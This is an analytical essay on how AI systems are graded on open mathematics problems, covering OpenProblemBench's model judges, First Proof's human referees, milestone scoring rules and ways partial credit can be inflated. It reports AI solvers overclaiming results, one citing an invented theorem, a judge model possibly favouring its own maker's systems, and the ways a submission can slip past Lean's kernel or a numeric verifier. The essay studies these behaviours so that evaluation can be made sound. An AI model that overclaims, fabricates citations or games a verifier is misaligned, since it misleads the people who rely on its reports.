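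The wiki is less useful for estimating how often systems succeed, because it probably under-records failures, which Tao complains go unreported. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he also warns that literature searches are often incomplete, so some apparent discoveries may turn out to be reproductions.

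## Progress judged by experts and by models

An evaluator can define a record or a restricted case in advance, and can compare a reproduced result with the published one. But most partial work on an open problem is free-form prose in which the solver proves some statements, sketches others and explains how they might lead to an answer. Lean can check the statements once someone has translated them into code, but only a judge who understands the problem can tell whether they remove the central difficulty.

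Judging AI proofs is hard even for specialists. First Proof, which tests AI systems on mathematicians' unpublished results, had no formal grading in its first round in February 2026. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the systems solved about eight of the ten problems but "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Their proofs sometimes contain a crucial mistake deep in a long calculation, or overstate a theorem they cite.

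First Proof's later rounds use mathematicians as judges. OpenProblemBench uses AI models, which can review far more work.

### How OpenProblemBench grades partial results

*OpenProblemBench*, released in October 2026, has 82 open problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. They range from Goldbach's conjecture (1742) to a question about work first posted in 2025. Seven AI systems each made one submission per problem, with up to 12 hours to work and no internet access. Four models then independently reviewed all 574 submissions, producing 2,296 reviews.

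The evaluators have no reference answers. They list what the problem requires, check the decisive steps and computations, and must judge the argument as written, without filling in a missing lemma. Each review ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Solved:** the submission establishes everything the problem requires.
- **Partial:** it establishes at least one relevant result beyond what the task supplied, but some requirements remain open.
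- **Unsolved:** it establishes no such result.

Evaluators then rate each partial result at one of three levels:

- **Trivial:** a direct use of standard methods, or an easy special case.
- **Nontrivial:** a meaningful family of cases, a better bound, or a reduction that removes part of the difficulty.
- **Breakthrough:** a result that overcomes a central obstacle and substantially changes the work that remains.

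An evaluator can also mark a review incomplete if it lacks the evidence to decide. The table shows the totals for each evaluator's verdicts on the same 574 submissions.

| Evaluator | Solved | Breakthrough | Nontrivial | Trivial | Unsolved | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 24 | 368 | 133 | 14 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 45 | 18 | 250 | 256 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38 | 19 | 363 | 154 | 0 | 0 |
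| Qwen3.8-Max | 36 | 14 | 271 | 225 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 149 | 75 | 1,252 | 768 | 44 | 8 |

Of the 2,296 reviews, 2,095 (91%) ended in a partial verdict and only 44 in an unsolved one. A long submission on a famous conjecture will nearly always contain some small true statement, so a partial verdict means little without its level. Because breakthroughs are rare, 96% of the partial verdicts were at the lower two levels, trivial and nontrivial. The scale therefore depends mostly on how evaluators distinguish between these two levels, and they do so differently. GPT-5.6 Sol called a quarter of its partial results trivial, while Kimi-K3 called almost half trivial.

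### How much the evaluators disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol credited GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system, with 15 solutions, Kimi-K3 credited it with 13, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max credited it with nine each. All four evaluators accepted the same eight submissions, and Sol accepted every submission that any of the others accepted. Astra's score therefore ranges from 11% to 18%, depending on the evaluator. Across all seven systems, eighteen problems received at least one solved verdict, and ten had a submission that all four evaluators judged solved.

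All four evaluators were also among the systems tested. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 of its 30 "solved" verdicts (73%) to the two OpenAI systems (itself and Astra), while the other three evaluators gave those two systems 37% to 42% of theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured proofs written in a familiar style, or it may have been better at finding gaps in the weaker systems' proofs. Telling these explanations apart would require a reliable outside check.

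The disagreement is greater over overclaims, which are claims to have established more than the argument shows. Typical examples are presenting a conditional proof as unconditional, or extending a finite check to infinitely many cases. GPT-5.6 Sol found overclaims in 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 82 submissions, Kimi-K3 in 60, Qwen3.8-Max in 62 and GLM-5.3 in 76. Only one of these 328 checks lacked a clear answer, so missing reviews do not explain the range. The harshest judge was the same company's larger model, so favouritism does not explain it either. Perhaps some evaluators counted any unsupported sentence in a long submission, while others counted only an exaggerated main result. For Astra, the counts ranged only from 0 to 7.

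Large differences between systems remain when the evaluator changes. If we count submissions rated solved, breakthrough or nontrivial, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes last under every evaluator, and Astra comes first under three of them and narrowly second under GLM-5.3. The order in the middle of the table depends mostly on the evaluator. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash comes second under GPT-5.6 Sol, with 75 of 82 submissions, and sixth under Qwen3.8-Max, with 38.

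The ratings can also change when the same system tries again. With GLM-5.3 judging both runs, Qwen3.8-Max was credited with seven solutions in one coding tool and five in another. One problem moved from breakthrough to solved, and three moved from solved to breakthrough. Each tool was run only once, so the results don't show how much of the difference was luck. Adding web access to the second setup left the number of solutions at five but raised the number of nontrivial and breakthrough results from 59 to 68.

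No human expert has validated these verdicts. *OpenProblemBench* recommends that specialists review a sample, including submissions that all four models accepted, because the models may share errors. In one submission, on a problem about networks drawn on surfaces, Kimi-K3 tested its program against a brute-force count, and the two agreed because both used the same wrong convention. An unrelated identity exposed the mistake. Four models trained on much the same literature could likewise all accept a false proof because they share an error.

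*QEDBench* (2026) compares seven model judges with human experts on university-level proofs. This material is easier than unsolved problems, and the experts know what a correct argument looks like.

### One bound short of a solution

One of the physics problems shows what can separate a partial result from a complete one. The problem concerns the number of ways to draw an arrow along each edge of a graph so that every vertex has as many arrows coming in as going out. The graph has n vertices, each with d neighbours, where d is even.

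Linus Pauling devised a simple estimate for a version of this question about ice. The graph has nd/2 edges, so there are 2^(nd/2) ways to draw the arrows without any restriction. At any one vertex, the fraction of these that balance is C(d, d/2)/2^d, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the d edges. If the vertices were independent, the number of balanced drawings would be

2^(nd/2) × (C(d, d/2)/2^d)^n.

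For a triangle, this gives 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. The true number is 2, because the arrows can run around the triangle in either direction. The estimate is wrong because the vertices are not independent.

Physicists compare graphs of different sizes by dividing the logarithm of the count by n. The open question was whether the error in this quantity shrinks to zero as d grows, however large the graph is.

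Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does if log log n grows more slowly than d^(1/3). This is a mild restriction, since n can still grow as fast as e^(e^x) for any x that grows more slowly than d^(1/3). But for each d, the theorem leaves out infinitely many larger graphs. The evaluator built on the same model rated the result partial and nontrivial.

Astra proved that the error is at most a constant times ((log d)/d)^(1/3). This bound does not depend on the number of vertices, so it covers graphs of every size. All four evaluators judged the problem solved. Astra had first tried several bounds that either did not shrink to zero or covered only special cases. It then wrote the count as an integral, used the graph's spectrum to separate out a small exceptional part, and bounded the rest.

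Qwen3.8-Max therefore lacked a bound independent of n. Removing the last restriction in its theorem required a different representation of the problem, even though the restriction looks small. An evaluator with only the partial proof would have had to guess whether that restriction was a technicality or the main difficulty.

Whether a partial result counts as a breakthrough depends on the same guess. Another problem is to determine when two Sklyanin algebras, structures defined by three parameters, are the same. Several systems arrived at the same rule, but most could not prove that it covers every case. Qwen3.8-Max left two gaps, one in the arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The evaluator built on Qwen3.8-Max rated that result a breakthrough and GLM-5.3's incomplete answer nontrivial.

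### Thirty mathematicians and 39 submissions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with human judges. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems, with up to 24 hours per system. One attempt failed for technical reasons, which left 39 submissions. Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June 2026 and graded the submissions without knowing which system had written them. Each submission received two or three reports, and an editorial board turned these into a single verdict.

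| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly save | 19 |

The top two verdicts count as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing submission. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to count a revision as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. This test is easier to apply than OpenProblemBench's "meaningful family" criterion, because referees make the same decision when they review papers for journals.

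A correct proof could be graded no lower than "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or lacked citations. Three systems passed Richard Schwartz's problem about Möbius bands by adapting his published proof of a similar theorem. Two of them even reused the labels in his diagrams without crediting the paper. Referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this.

The editors' summaries mention few open disagreements. On one submission, a referee recommended minor revisions and another called it essentially flawless. On another, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Neither dispute affected whether the submission passed.

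A later use of the reports suggests more disagreement than this. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used them to test automatic graders, keeping only submissions on which the referees agreed. Excluding one error-prone system left 29 or 30 submissions, and the referees agreed on only 16 of them. Many of the disagreements were probably over details, such as whether a good proof was flawless or needed small changes. *RMA* (2026) describes a separate round of expert grading, with a stricter rule for First Proof's first batch. At least three experts judge each problem, and the result is "inconclusive" unless they all agree.

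### What referees did with incomplete proofs

First Proof's categories rate how easily someone could repair a proof, not how much the solver has established. A submission can therefore contain real progress and still get the lowest verdict.

This happened on a geometry problem by Larry Guth that no system solved. ProofCouncil, a system built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, made progress beyond the published literature, and its submission made clear that it did not prove the full result. It reduced the problem to an inequality, but referees rejected the submission because they saw no reason to think that the inequality was true or easier to prove. They also rejected the answer from GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, which cited a theorem that does not appear in the Guth paper it credited. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. On OpenProblemBench's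 scale, the ProofCouncil submission would probably be a nontrivial partial result and the GPT-5.5 Pro answer would be unsolved.

An incomplete answer could also pass. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a problem about weights that add up to 1, where each weight is kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, reaching that total requires keeping at least two weights. The chance of this is 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 is not one of those values.

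Milojević and Sudakov, who posed the problem, had proved that the property holds for every p up to 10^(−46). They suspect that it may hold for all p up to 1/3, but think that proving this could be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved that the property fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the property holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. The 2/k result appeared to be new. Neither answer covers the whole range, and neither contains the other. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer.

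The standard for a gap also depends on the grading policy. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes two such policies. In the policy for olympiad solutions, a gap is substantial if the missing argument is nontrivial. In the policy for research-level proofs, a gap can be minor even when the proof of a nontrivial lemma is missing, as long as the solver states the lemma and gives a coherent route to proving it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails.

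ProofCouncil's submission on a problem about matroids, which generalise the idea of independent vectors, relied on a supposedly known fact that was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the editors rejected the submission. The olympiad policy would also treat the gap as substantial, but the research policy might treat it as minor, although the false citations could count against the submission.

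For its third batch in October 2026, First Proof replaced the four categories with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (*Third Batch*, 2026). Correctness scores run from −1 to 1, and a submission passes with an average of at least 0.5. A wrong proof can score lower than a withheld answer, which scores zero (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Anthropic's entry, Siege, withheld half of its answers and passed three problems. ProofCouncil passed nine, but Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

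### Judging with an answer at hand

First Proof's contributors had solved their problems before the test, apart from the range of p that Milojević and Sudakov left open, so the referees could compare a submission with a finished argument. One referee wrote that ProofCouncil's work on Guth's problem had some of the ideas in his solution but "not the most novel idea". On two other problems, referees could reject a submission partly because the system had set out to prove something false. When a problem is open, nobody knows which idea is decisive or whether the statement is true. First Proof therefore tests how well people can grade a proof, but not whether they can tell how close an attempt is to an unknown solution.

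On a problem about a randomly driven equation, ProofCouncil took a different route from the contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees knew the contributors' solution and still rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

Experts can also check a claimed full solution to an open problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that three outside specialists judged one of the system's solutions to be new and its argument likely correct. These specialists had a complete argument to examine, whereas rating a fragment as a breakthrough also requires a judgment about the unwritten part.

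Human review of every OpenProblemBench submission would be expensive. At two reports each, the 574 submissions would need 1,148 reports, about fifteen times the minimum that First Proof needed for its 39. Reviewing a sample would be cheaper and could show how often the models accept false proofs or miss overclaims. It would be less useful for checking the levels of partial progress, because the specialists would not know the solutions to most of the 82 problems either.

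## Combining milestones into one score

How a designer combines milestone results into one score can change which system ranks first, even when reviewers agree on exactly which milestones each system has passed.

In an invented example, a problem has five milestones, which experts estimate would take a specialist 1, 2, 5, 12 and 80 weeks. System A passes only the first three milestones, and System B passes only the fourth.

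### One set of results, several rankings

One option is a weighted sum,

S = Σ w_i m_i = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₅m₅,

where m_i is 1 if the system passed milestone i and 0 if it did not, and the weights w_i add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.2, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2. If the designer makes the weights proportional to the estimated time, each of the 100 weeks is worth 0.01, so A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.12. The order reverses because the fourth milestone now counts for more than the first three put together.

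Equal weights ignore difficulty, while time weights give 80% of the credit to the last milestone. A designer who dislikes both might weight each milestone by the square root of its time. A's three milestones would then total 1 + 1.41 + 2.24 = 4.65 and B's one would be worth 3.46, so A would lead again.

A weighted sum assumes that a milestone is worth the same whichever others a system has passed, and that enough easy milestones can make up for a hard one. A designer who rejects the idea of making up for a hard milestone with easy ones can score each system by the hardest milestone it reached:

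H = the largest i for which m_i = 1.

This rule ignores everything else a system did, so it makes sense only if a system that passes a hard milestone could also have passed the easier ones. B failed three easier milestones, which suggests either that the assumption is wrong here or that B was lucky. A stricter rule counts only an unbroken run from the easiest milestone upwards:

L = the largest k for which m₁ = m₂ = … = m_k = 1, or 0 if m₁ = 0.

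| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, time weights | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weighted sum, square root of time | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Hardest milestone reached | 3 | 4 |
| Unbroken run | 3 | 0 |

An ordered category uses labels instead of numbers. The designer writes a condition for each label and gives a result the highest label whose condition it meets, as *OpenProblemBench* does with trivial, nontrivial and breakthrough results. This assumes that the labels have a clear order, but not that the steps between them are equal. Averages are therefore meaningless, because the labels don't determine which numbers to average. Suppose one system has four nontrivial results and another has two trivial results and two breakthroughs. If the labels count as 1, 2 and 3, both systems average 2. If a breakthrough counts as 10 instead, the second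 system averages 5.5.

If one system passes every milestone that another passes and at least one more, it never scores lower, whichever rule is used, and it scores higher under any weighted sum with positive weights. A and B passed no milestones in common, so neither has this kind of lead. A list of the milestones each one passed would give a reader more information than any row of the table.

### When milestones come in order

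Passing one milestone can logically imply passing others, as in the hypergraph problem, where passing the single challenge also means passing the warm-up. If B's fourth milestone implied the first three, B would pass all four. Its time-weighted score would rise from 0.12 to 0.20 and its equal-weighted score from 0.2 to 0.8, and B would beat A under every rule in the table. The designer would then have to check whether the 12 weeks covered all the work from the start. If they did, adding the 8 weeks for the earlier milestones would count that work twice.

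Milestones often have only a partial order. In the fair-division problem, a proof for three agents and a proof for agents with identical rankings are both special cases, and neither implies the other. Putting such results in a single sequence would penalise a solver for starting with the wrong one. The checkpoints that Miao and colleagues use for published proofs record which claims depend on others, so a scorer can apply an order only where the argument has one.

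A solver may also pass a milestone on some attempts and fail it on others. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI gave other models four attempts each. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each succeeded twice. If any success sets m_i to 1, the three models tie. If m_i is the share of successful attempts, they score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. With only four attempts each, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference, since a system with a true success rate of one half would succeed exactly once in four attempts a quarter of the time.

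### Notability tiers and contributors' estimates

In the invented example, the weights came from experts' guesses about time. Epoch AI collected similar guesses for its open problems, along with a judgement of how much a solution would matter. It sorts the problems into four notability tiers. The examples below come from its post launching the pilot.

| Tier | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
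| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions | A better lower bound for one family of Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this calibre, but few people outside the subfield would take much interest | Surfaces of a certain type with arbitrarily many singular points |
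| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial with symmetry group M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the year's best results | An algorithm that decides whether passing a knot's string through itself once is enough to untie it |

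Epoch AI ranks the tiers but doesn't assign them numbers. When more than one tier seemed plausible, it chose the lower one, because downgrading a problem after someone had solved it would be disappointing.

Contributors guessed at attempts and time for each problem, and estimated how likely it was that the problem could be solved as stated. In the pilot, estimates of how many mathematicians had seriously attempted a problem ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The table compares the estimates for the hypergraph problem with those for the M23 problem, which are from Epoch AI's page *Inverse Galois*.

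| Estimate | Hypergraph problem | M23 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians who know it well | About 10 | About 100 |
| Mathematicians who have seriously tried it | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Time for an expert to solve it | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Notability | Moderately interesting | Major advance |
| Where a solution would appear | A standard specialty journal | A strong specialty journal |
| Chance that it can be solved as stated | 95–99% | 95–99% |

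Weights based on the number of attempts would be equal for the two problems. Weights based on time would make M23 count between one and twelve times as much as the other problem, depending on which ends of the time ranges the designer used. M23 is two tiers higher, but nobody has said how much more weight a tier should add.

The time guesses are the most convenient source of weights because they are already numbers, but the contributors warned that the guesses may be no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks they still hold a little information because they range so widely.

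Even much smaller errors would make it unclear which system is ahead in the invented example. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, A's milestones might represent anything from 4 to 16 weeks of work, and B's anything from 6 to 24. The 80-week guess affects both scores, even though neither system passed that milestone. If the true figure were 800 weeks, A would score about 0.010 and B about 0.015, around an eighth of their earlier scores.

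Solvability matters mainly for interpreting failures. Epoch AI aimed for problems that its contributors considered at least 80% likely to be solvable, though mathematicians who gave a figure between 50% and 80% were often very unsure. Failing on a problem with a 50% chance of being solvable is weaker evidence of inability than failing on M23.

### Importance, difficulty and closeness

A weight can represent how much a result matters, how hard it was to obtain or how much nearer it brings a full solution. These can differ greatly for the same result. The Fields medallist Enrico Bombieri called Ken Ono's research on the Riemann hypothesis a "major breakthrough", according to Scientific American. Bombieri was praising the work's importance, and Ono himself said it would be unfounded to take it as a sign that a proof was near.

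To measure closeness, a scheme would need the expected work left before and after each milestone. Suppose B's fourth milestone belongs to a method that can never reach the full solution. It would still have taken 12 weeks and might be worth publishing, but its weight for closeness would be zero. A lemma that took one week to prove might remove nearly all the remaining work if it linked the problem to a known theorem. Experts can guess at importance and difficulty by comparing a problem with others they know, but to estimate closeness they need some idea of what the solution will look like.

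Expert-weeks measure human effort, and a system might find a 12-week milestone easier than a 2-week one. The estimates can be badly wrong even for people. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom notes that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and learned this only when someone found a short, elegant proof. Daniel Litt expects that many of the problems "can only really be evaluated in retrospect".

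Epoch AI has already had to revise an importance rating. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved the hypergraph problem, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that Brian's publication plans matched his earlier assessment of the problem. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it fell below the minimum standard of notability, regardless of what the AI solution contained. Epoch AI did not say which part of the standard the problem failed, but the conjecture came from a 2019 paper, too recent for the lowest tier's ten-year condition. In a weighted score, removing the problem would have cut its weight to zero, and every model credited with solving it would have lost points.

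If developers train a system on the score, the weights also affect what the system attempts, unless the developers use rewards that don't change the best strategy.

### The UnsolvedMath protocol

*Open Mathematical Problems as an AI Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) proposes scoring a system's proving from 0 to 5, based on how many verified subgoals it completes and how difficult they are. The problems come from UnsolvedMath, a collection by the paper's author, Przemek Chojecki. Literature search, proof checking and formalization each get a separate score.

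Scoring these abilities separately prevents strength in one from hiding the lack of another. For example, GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of Erdős's problems, which would have earned it a high score for literature search and little or nothing for proving. A combined score could have made it look like a moderately good prover.

The proving scale still has to balance the number of milestones against their difficulty, so its designer must choose weights, as with any other sum. Rounding can make the effect of that choice worse. As an illustration (not Chojecki's formula), suppose a designer multiplied the weighted sums for A and B by 5 and rounded to the nearest whole number. With equal weights, A would get 3 and B would get 1. With time weights, A would get 0 and B would get 1, so A's three milestones would score the same as no progress.

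UnsolvedMath also grades whole problems by difficulty, but its five levels are too coarse to supply reliable weights. They run from level 1 ("tractable"), for problems that may be within reach of current techniques, to level 5, for the Millennium Prize Problems and others of similar difficulty. The January 2026 version had 1,146 problems, with 662 at level 1 and 136 at level 5, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. All 632 of its Erdős problems are in the lowest three levels. Levels 2 and 3 contain only 128 problems in total, so at least 504 of the Erdős problems must be at level 1. Even Erdős's 1931 problem is at level 3 or lower. Chojecki acknowledges that difficulty is subjective.

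### Benchmarks that publish a history instead

Epoch AI does not publish a percentage score for each system on its open problems. It retires a problem once someone solves it, because later systems could look up the answer, so systems released at different times are tested on different lists. A percentage would also be hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the problems have solutions. If between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems are unsolvable, then 30 to 45 are solvable, and a system that solved 15 would have solved between a third and a half of the solvable ones.

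Epoch AI instead keeps a running count of confirmed solutions and encourages readers to ask which tiers AI systems have reached. A reader might conclude, for example, that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but not yet made a major advance. Bloom goes further and writes that success on the collection "will not be captured by a single number". He wants people to ask whether a solution's methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how mathematicians understand the area.

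Even a count depends on rules about who gets credit. In August 2026 a team solved the M23 problem with AI's help, and Epoch AI marked it as solved by humans because it wasn't clear that AI had supplied the core ideas. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of size 668, the k = 167 case of the Hadamard conjecture, after a report that named three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label, applied it to several problems and suggested counting these as AI solutions in analyses that need a simple split between humans and AI. This change could have raised a count of AI solutions without any new mathematics.

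*Formal Conjectures* tracks how its open problems change over time. Every system starts at 0%, because an open statement has no formal proof when the list is set. *Formal Conjectures* reports that 17 statements in one fixed set of 100 have since moved to "solved". Thirteen of these have a formal proof, one followed from another newly settled conjecture, and three had already been solved. The 17% is not any one system's score, and part of it reflects better knowledge of the literature. SqueezeBench also keeps a history of its records. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* describes a set of 500 unsolved questions from many fields. Researchers evaluate models on these questions over time, with help from automated validators and a community of reviewers.

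A history shows what people and machines have achieved, but it is a poor way to compare two systems. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, argues for a success rate because readers can't tell from reports of individual AI solutions how often a system succeeds, what a solution costs on average or whether another model would have done better on the same problems. Readers can work these out when systems are tested on a fixed list of problems, like the one in FrontierMath Erdős.

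A drawback of a plain success rate is that it gives every problem the same weight. Bloom chose the problems for FrontierMath Erdős by hand, which limits how far they can differ in importance. *OEIS Open* acknowledges that current data cannot reliably show how much interest mathematicians have taken in its conjectures. A system could therefore earn the same credit for a conjecture that many people had tried to prove as for one that nobody had seriously attempted.

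## How partial credit can be earned without progress

When every conjecture counts the same, a solver scores highest by working through the ones nobody has seriously tried. It can do this without cheating, and all its proofs may be correct. A partial-credit score can rise in several ways like this without the open problem getting any easier. In other cases the fault is in the check, or in what the people running the solver choose to publish.

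### Collecting many easy cases

A scheme that adds up points encourages a solver to collect the easiest ones, and some problems, such as Problem 414 in Bloom's catalogue, have an endless supply. The problem concerns sequences that start with any positive whole number, where each later term is the previous term plus its number of divisors. Starting from 1 gives 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 12, ... Starting from 3 gives 3, 5, 7, and from there the two sequences are identical. The open question is whether the sequences from every pair of starting numbers eventually meet.

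A computer can test all starting numbers up to some limit, and then raise the limit. *Kernel-Checked Frontier Certificates for Erdős Problem 414* (2026) proves a finite statement about the problem in Lean, using stored computations. A program can reproduce the computation for 10^9 in under a minute. The paper states that the conjecture "is as open as before". A scheme that gave a point for every factor of ten would still award nine points for reaching a billion, and there would be no limit to the total.

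The best remedy is to cap the total credit for finite checks at a fixed share, so that a solver needs an argument covering infinitely many cases to earn more. Someone still has to judge that argument, because an infinite family can be trivial too. In the Goldbach plan, a one-line argument covered every number that is twice a prime.

Some problems on a long list can be easy, just as some cases of a single problem can be. Bloom used to criticise people for treating his website of Erdős problems as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Tao's view that current models are "very good at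 scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". Bloom responded by picking 68 conjectures by hand, a selection he calls a very personal judgement.

### Choosing the milestone after seeing the result

A long attempt at a hard problem usually produces some true statements. If the solver can choose one of them as the milestone afterwards, it will nearly always have reached a milestone. Suppose an attempt could produce any of 20 side results, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance of producing at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the solver had named one result in advance, the chance of producing that result would have been 10%.

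An answer can also earn credit by solving a reading of the problem that its author didn't intend. When experts graded 200 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, 63 (31.5%) were valid under some reading of the question, but only 13 (6.5%) were valid under the reading Erdős intended. Google DeepMind reported the lower figure as the share that was meaningfully correct. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning papers into Lean code, suggests that complete Lean proofs would close the gap between claimed and real solutions. Requiring such proofs would expose the 137 flawed answers, but it would not expose the 50 that were valid only under an unintended reading unless someone had first checked that the formal statement matched Erdős's meaning.

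A formal statement can also be weaker than the famous problem it accompanies. An earlier agent resolved nine statements, but the one for problem 138 was a variant, also posed by Erdős, and problem 138 itself remained open. For problem 12, the agent settled two of the three parts. The nine statements came from only seven problems, so even an accurate count depends on whether it counts statements or problems.

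The obvious precaution is to publish the exact wording of each milestone, with a date, before anyone starts work on the problem. Unplanned results can be listed separately. Epoch AI did this with its extra attempts on FrontierMath Erdős, which it reported in full but left out of the score.

### Restating the problem as a lemma

A solver can prove that a conjecture follows from some other statement and announce that only that statement remains to be proved. If the statement is as hard as the conjecture, as Lemma 5 is in the Goldbach plan, the problem is no easier than before. If the solver also doesn't say that the statement is unproved, this is one of the overclaims that OpenProblemBench's evaluators looked for.

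Problem 414 also has restatements of this kind. A mathematician named Li proved that some criteria are equivalent to the conjecture and that others are sufficient for it. According to *Kernel-Checked Frontier Certificates for Erdős Problem 414*, nobody has shown that any of these criteria holds. Li's theorems are correct and may turn out to be useful, but a scheme that gave credit for each one would reward restating the same gap several times.

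Restatements can also inflate a score when they are listed as separate problems. Bloom chose his conjectures so that settling one should not immediately settle another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is listed as three conjectures, that the plane needs exactly 5, 6 or 7 colours. A proof that it needs 5 would prove one and disprove the other two, earning 3 of 68 points, more than Astra scored in the whole test.

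The remedy for equivalent entries is to count them once. A designer can withhold credit for a reduction until someone uses it to prove something new about the original problem, such as an unsolved case or a better bound. Referees applied a looser version of this test when they rejected ProofCouncil's reduction of Guth's problem because they saw no reason to think the remaining inequality was any easier.

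### Passing the verifier without the idea

A verifier tests for something the right idea would produce, not for the idea itself. In the hypergraph problem, the idea was a general construction, but the verifier tested only whether a program produced large enough hypergraphs for selected values of n. After GPT-5.4 Pro's success, three other models wrote programs that passed. Epoch AI did not check whether they could also prove the general result, so they may have found a full construction or one that works only in the range tested. HorizonMath had a cruder form of this weakness, in which 50 answers had the right digits but used forbidden methods.

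Passing a Lean check without a proof is harder. A submission can attempt it by using a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check, inserting a statement into Lean's memory without passing it through the kernel, or handing a calculation to compiled code, whose result the kernel does not recheck. Comparator catches all three because it checks the whole proof afresh and rejects the extra axiom that compiled code needs. Evaluators still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment in which Comparator runs.

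The strongest protection for numerical verifiers is a final check by a human. When a verifier accepts a solution, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page, but adds the solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. This is practical because successes are rare, so a mathematician has to read only a handful of accepted answers rather than thousands of failed ones.

### Replacing insight with large-scale search

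Whether a search is feasible depends on how many computers someone is willing to use. At a million candidates a second, one machine needs about 32 years to go through 10^15 candidates, while a thousand machines need less than 12 days. A contributor who calls a problem out of reach for search may be thinking of one machine, when an AI company can pay for a thousand.

A record found by search is still a real record, but it does not show that the system understood anything new. The tests of AlphaEvolve show how hard this is to judge. According to Quanta Magazine, the system made small improvements on 23 of 67 problems, matched the best known result on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team got them in a day or two each, without being experts in many of the fields.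 Saving that much labour may be what a user cares about most, but it is different from having an idea that experts lacked.

An evaluator can separate an AI system's contribution from the results of ordinary search by giving an ordinary search program the same computing budget and crediting the system only for what it achieves beyond that. A tight time limit on the submitted answer, like SqueezeBench's, prevents exhaustive search within the answer itself but not search done beforehand. To account for that earlier search, an evaluator needs the solver's logs and total computing time.

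### Reporting only the successes

Suppose one company tries its system on 20 open problems and solves ten, while another tries 1,000 and solves ten. Both announce ten solutions, though the first system solved half of the problems it tried and the second solved 1%. When OpenAI published AI solutions to ten problems on 1 August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

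Tao addressed this in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, which he published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). As Adamczewski and Bloom report, he finds four things missing from most announcements:

- **Failures:** people don't disclose which problems they tried without success, so nobody can work out a success rate.
- **Costs:** they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power.
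- **Human help:** without the prompts and conversations, readers can't tell how far a mathematician steered the search.
- **Contamination:** it is often unclear how much of the solution already existed in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that people rarely test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to solve them or which current models are better.

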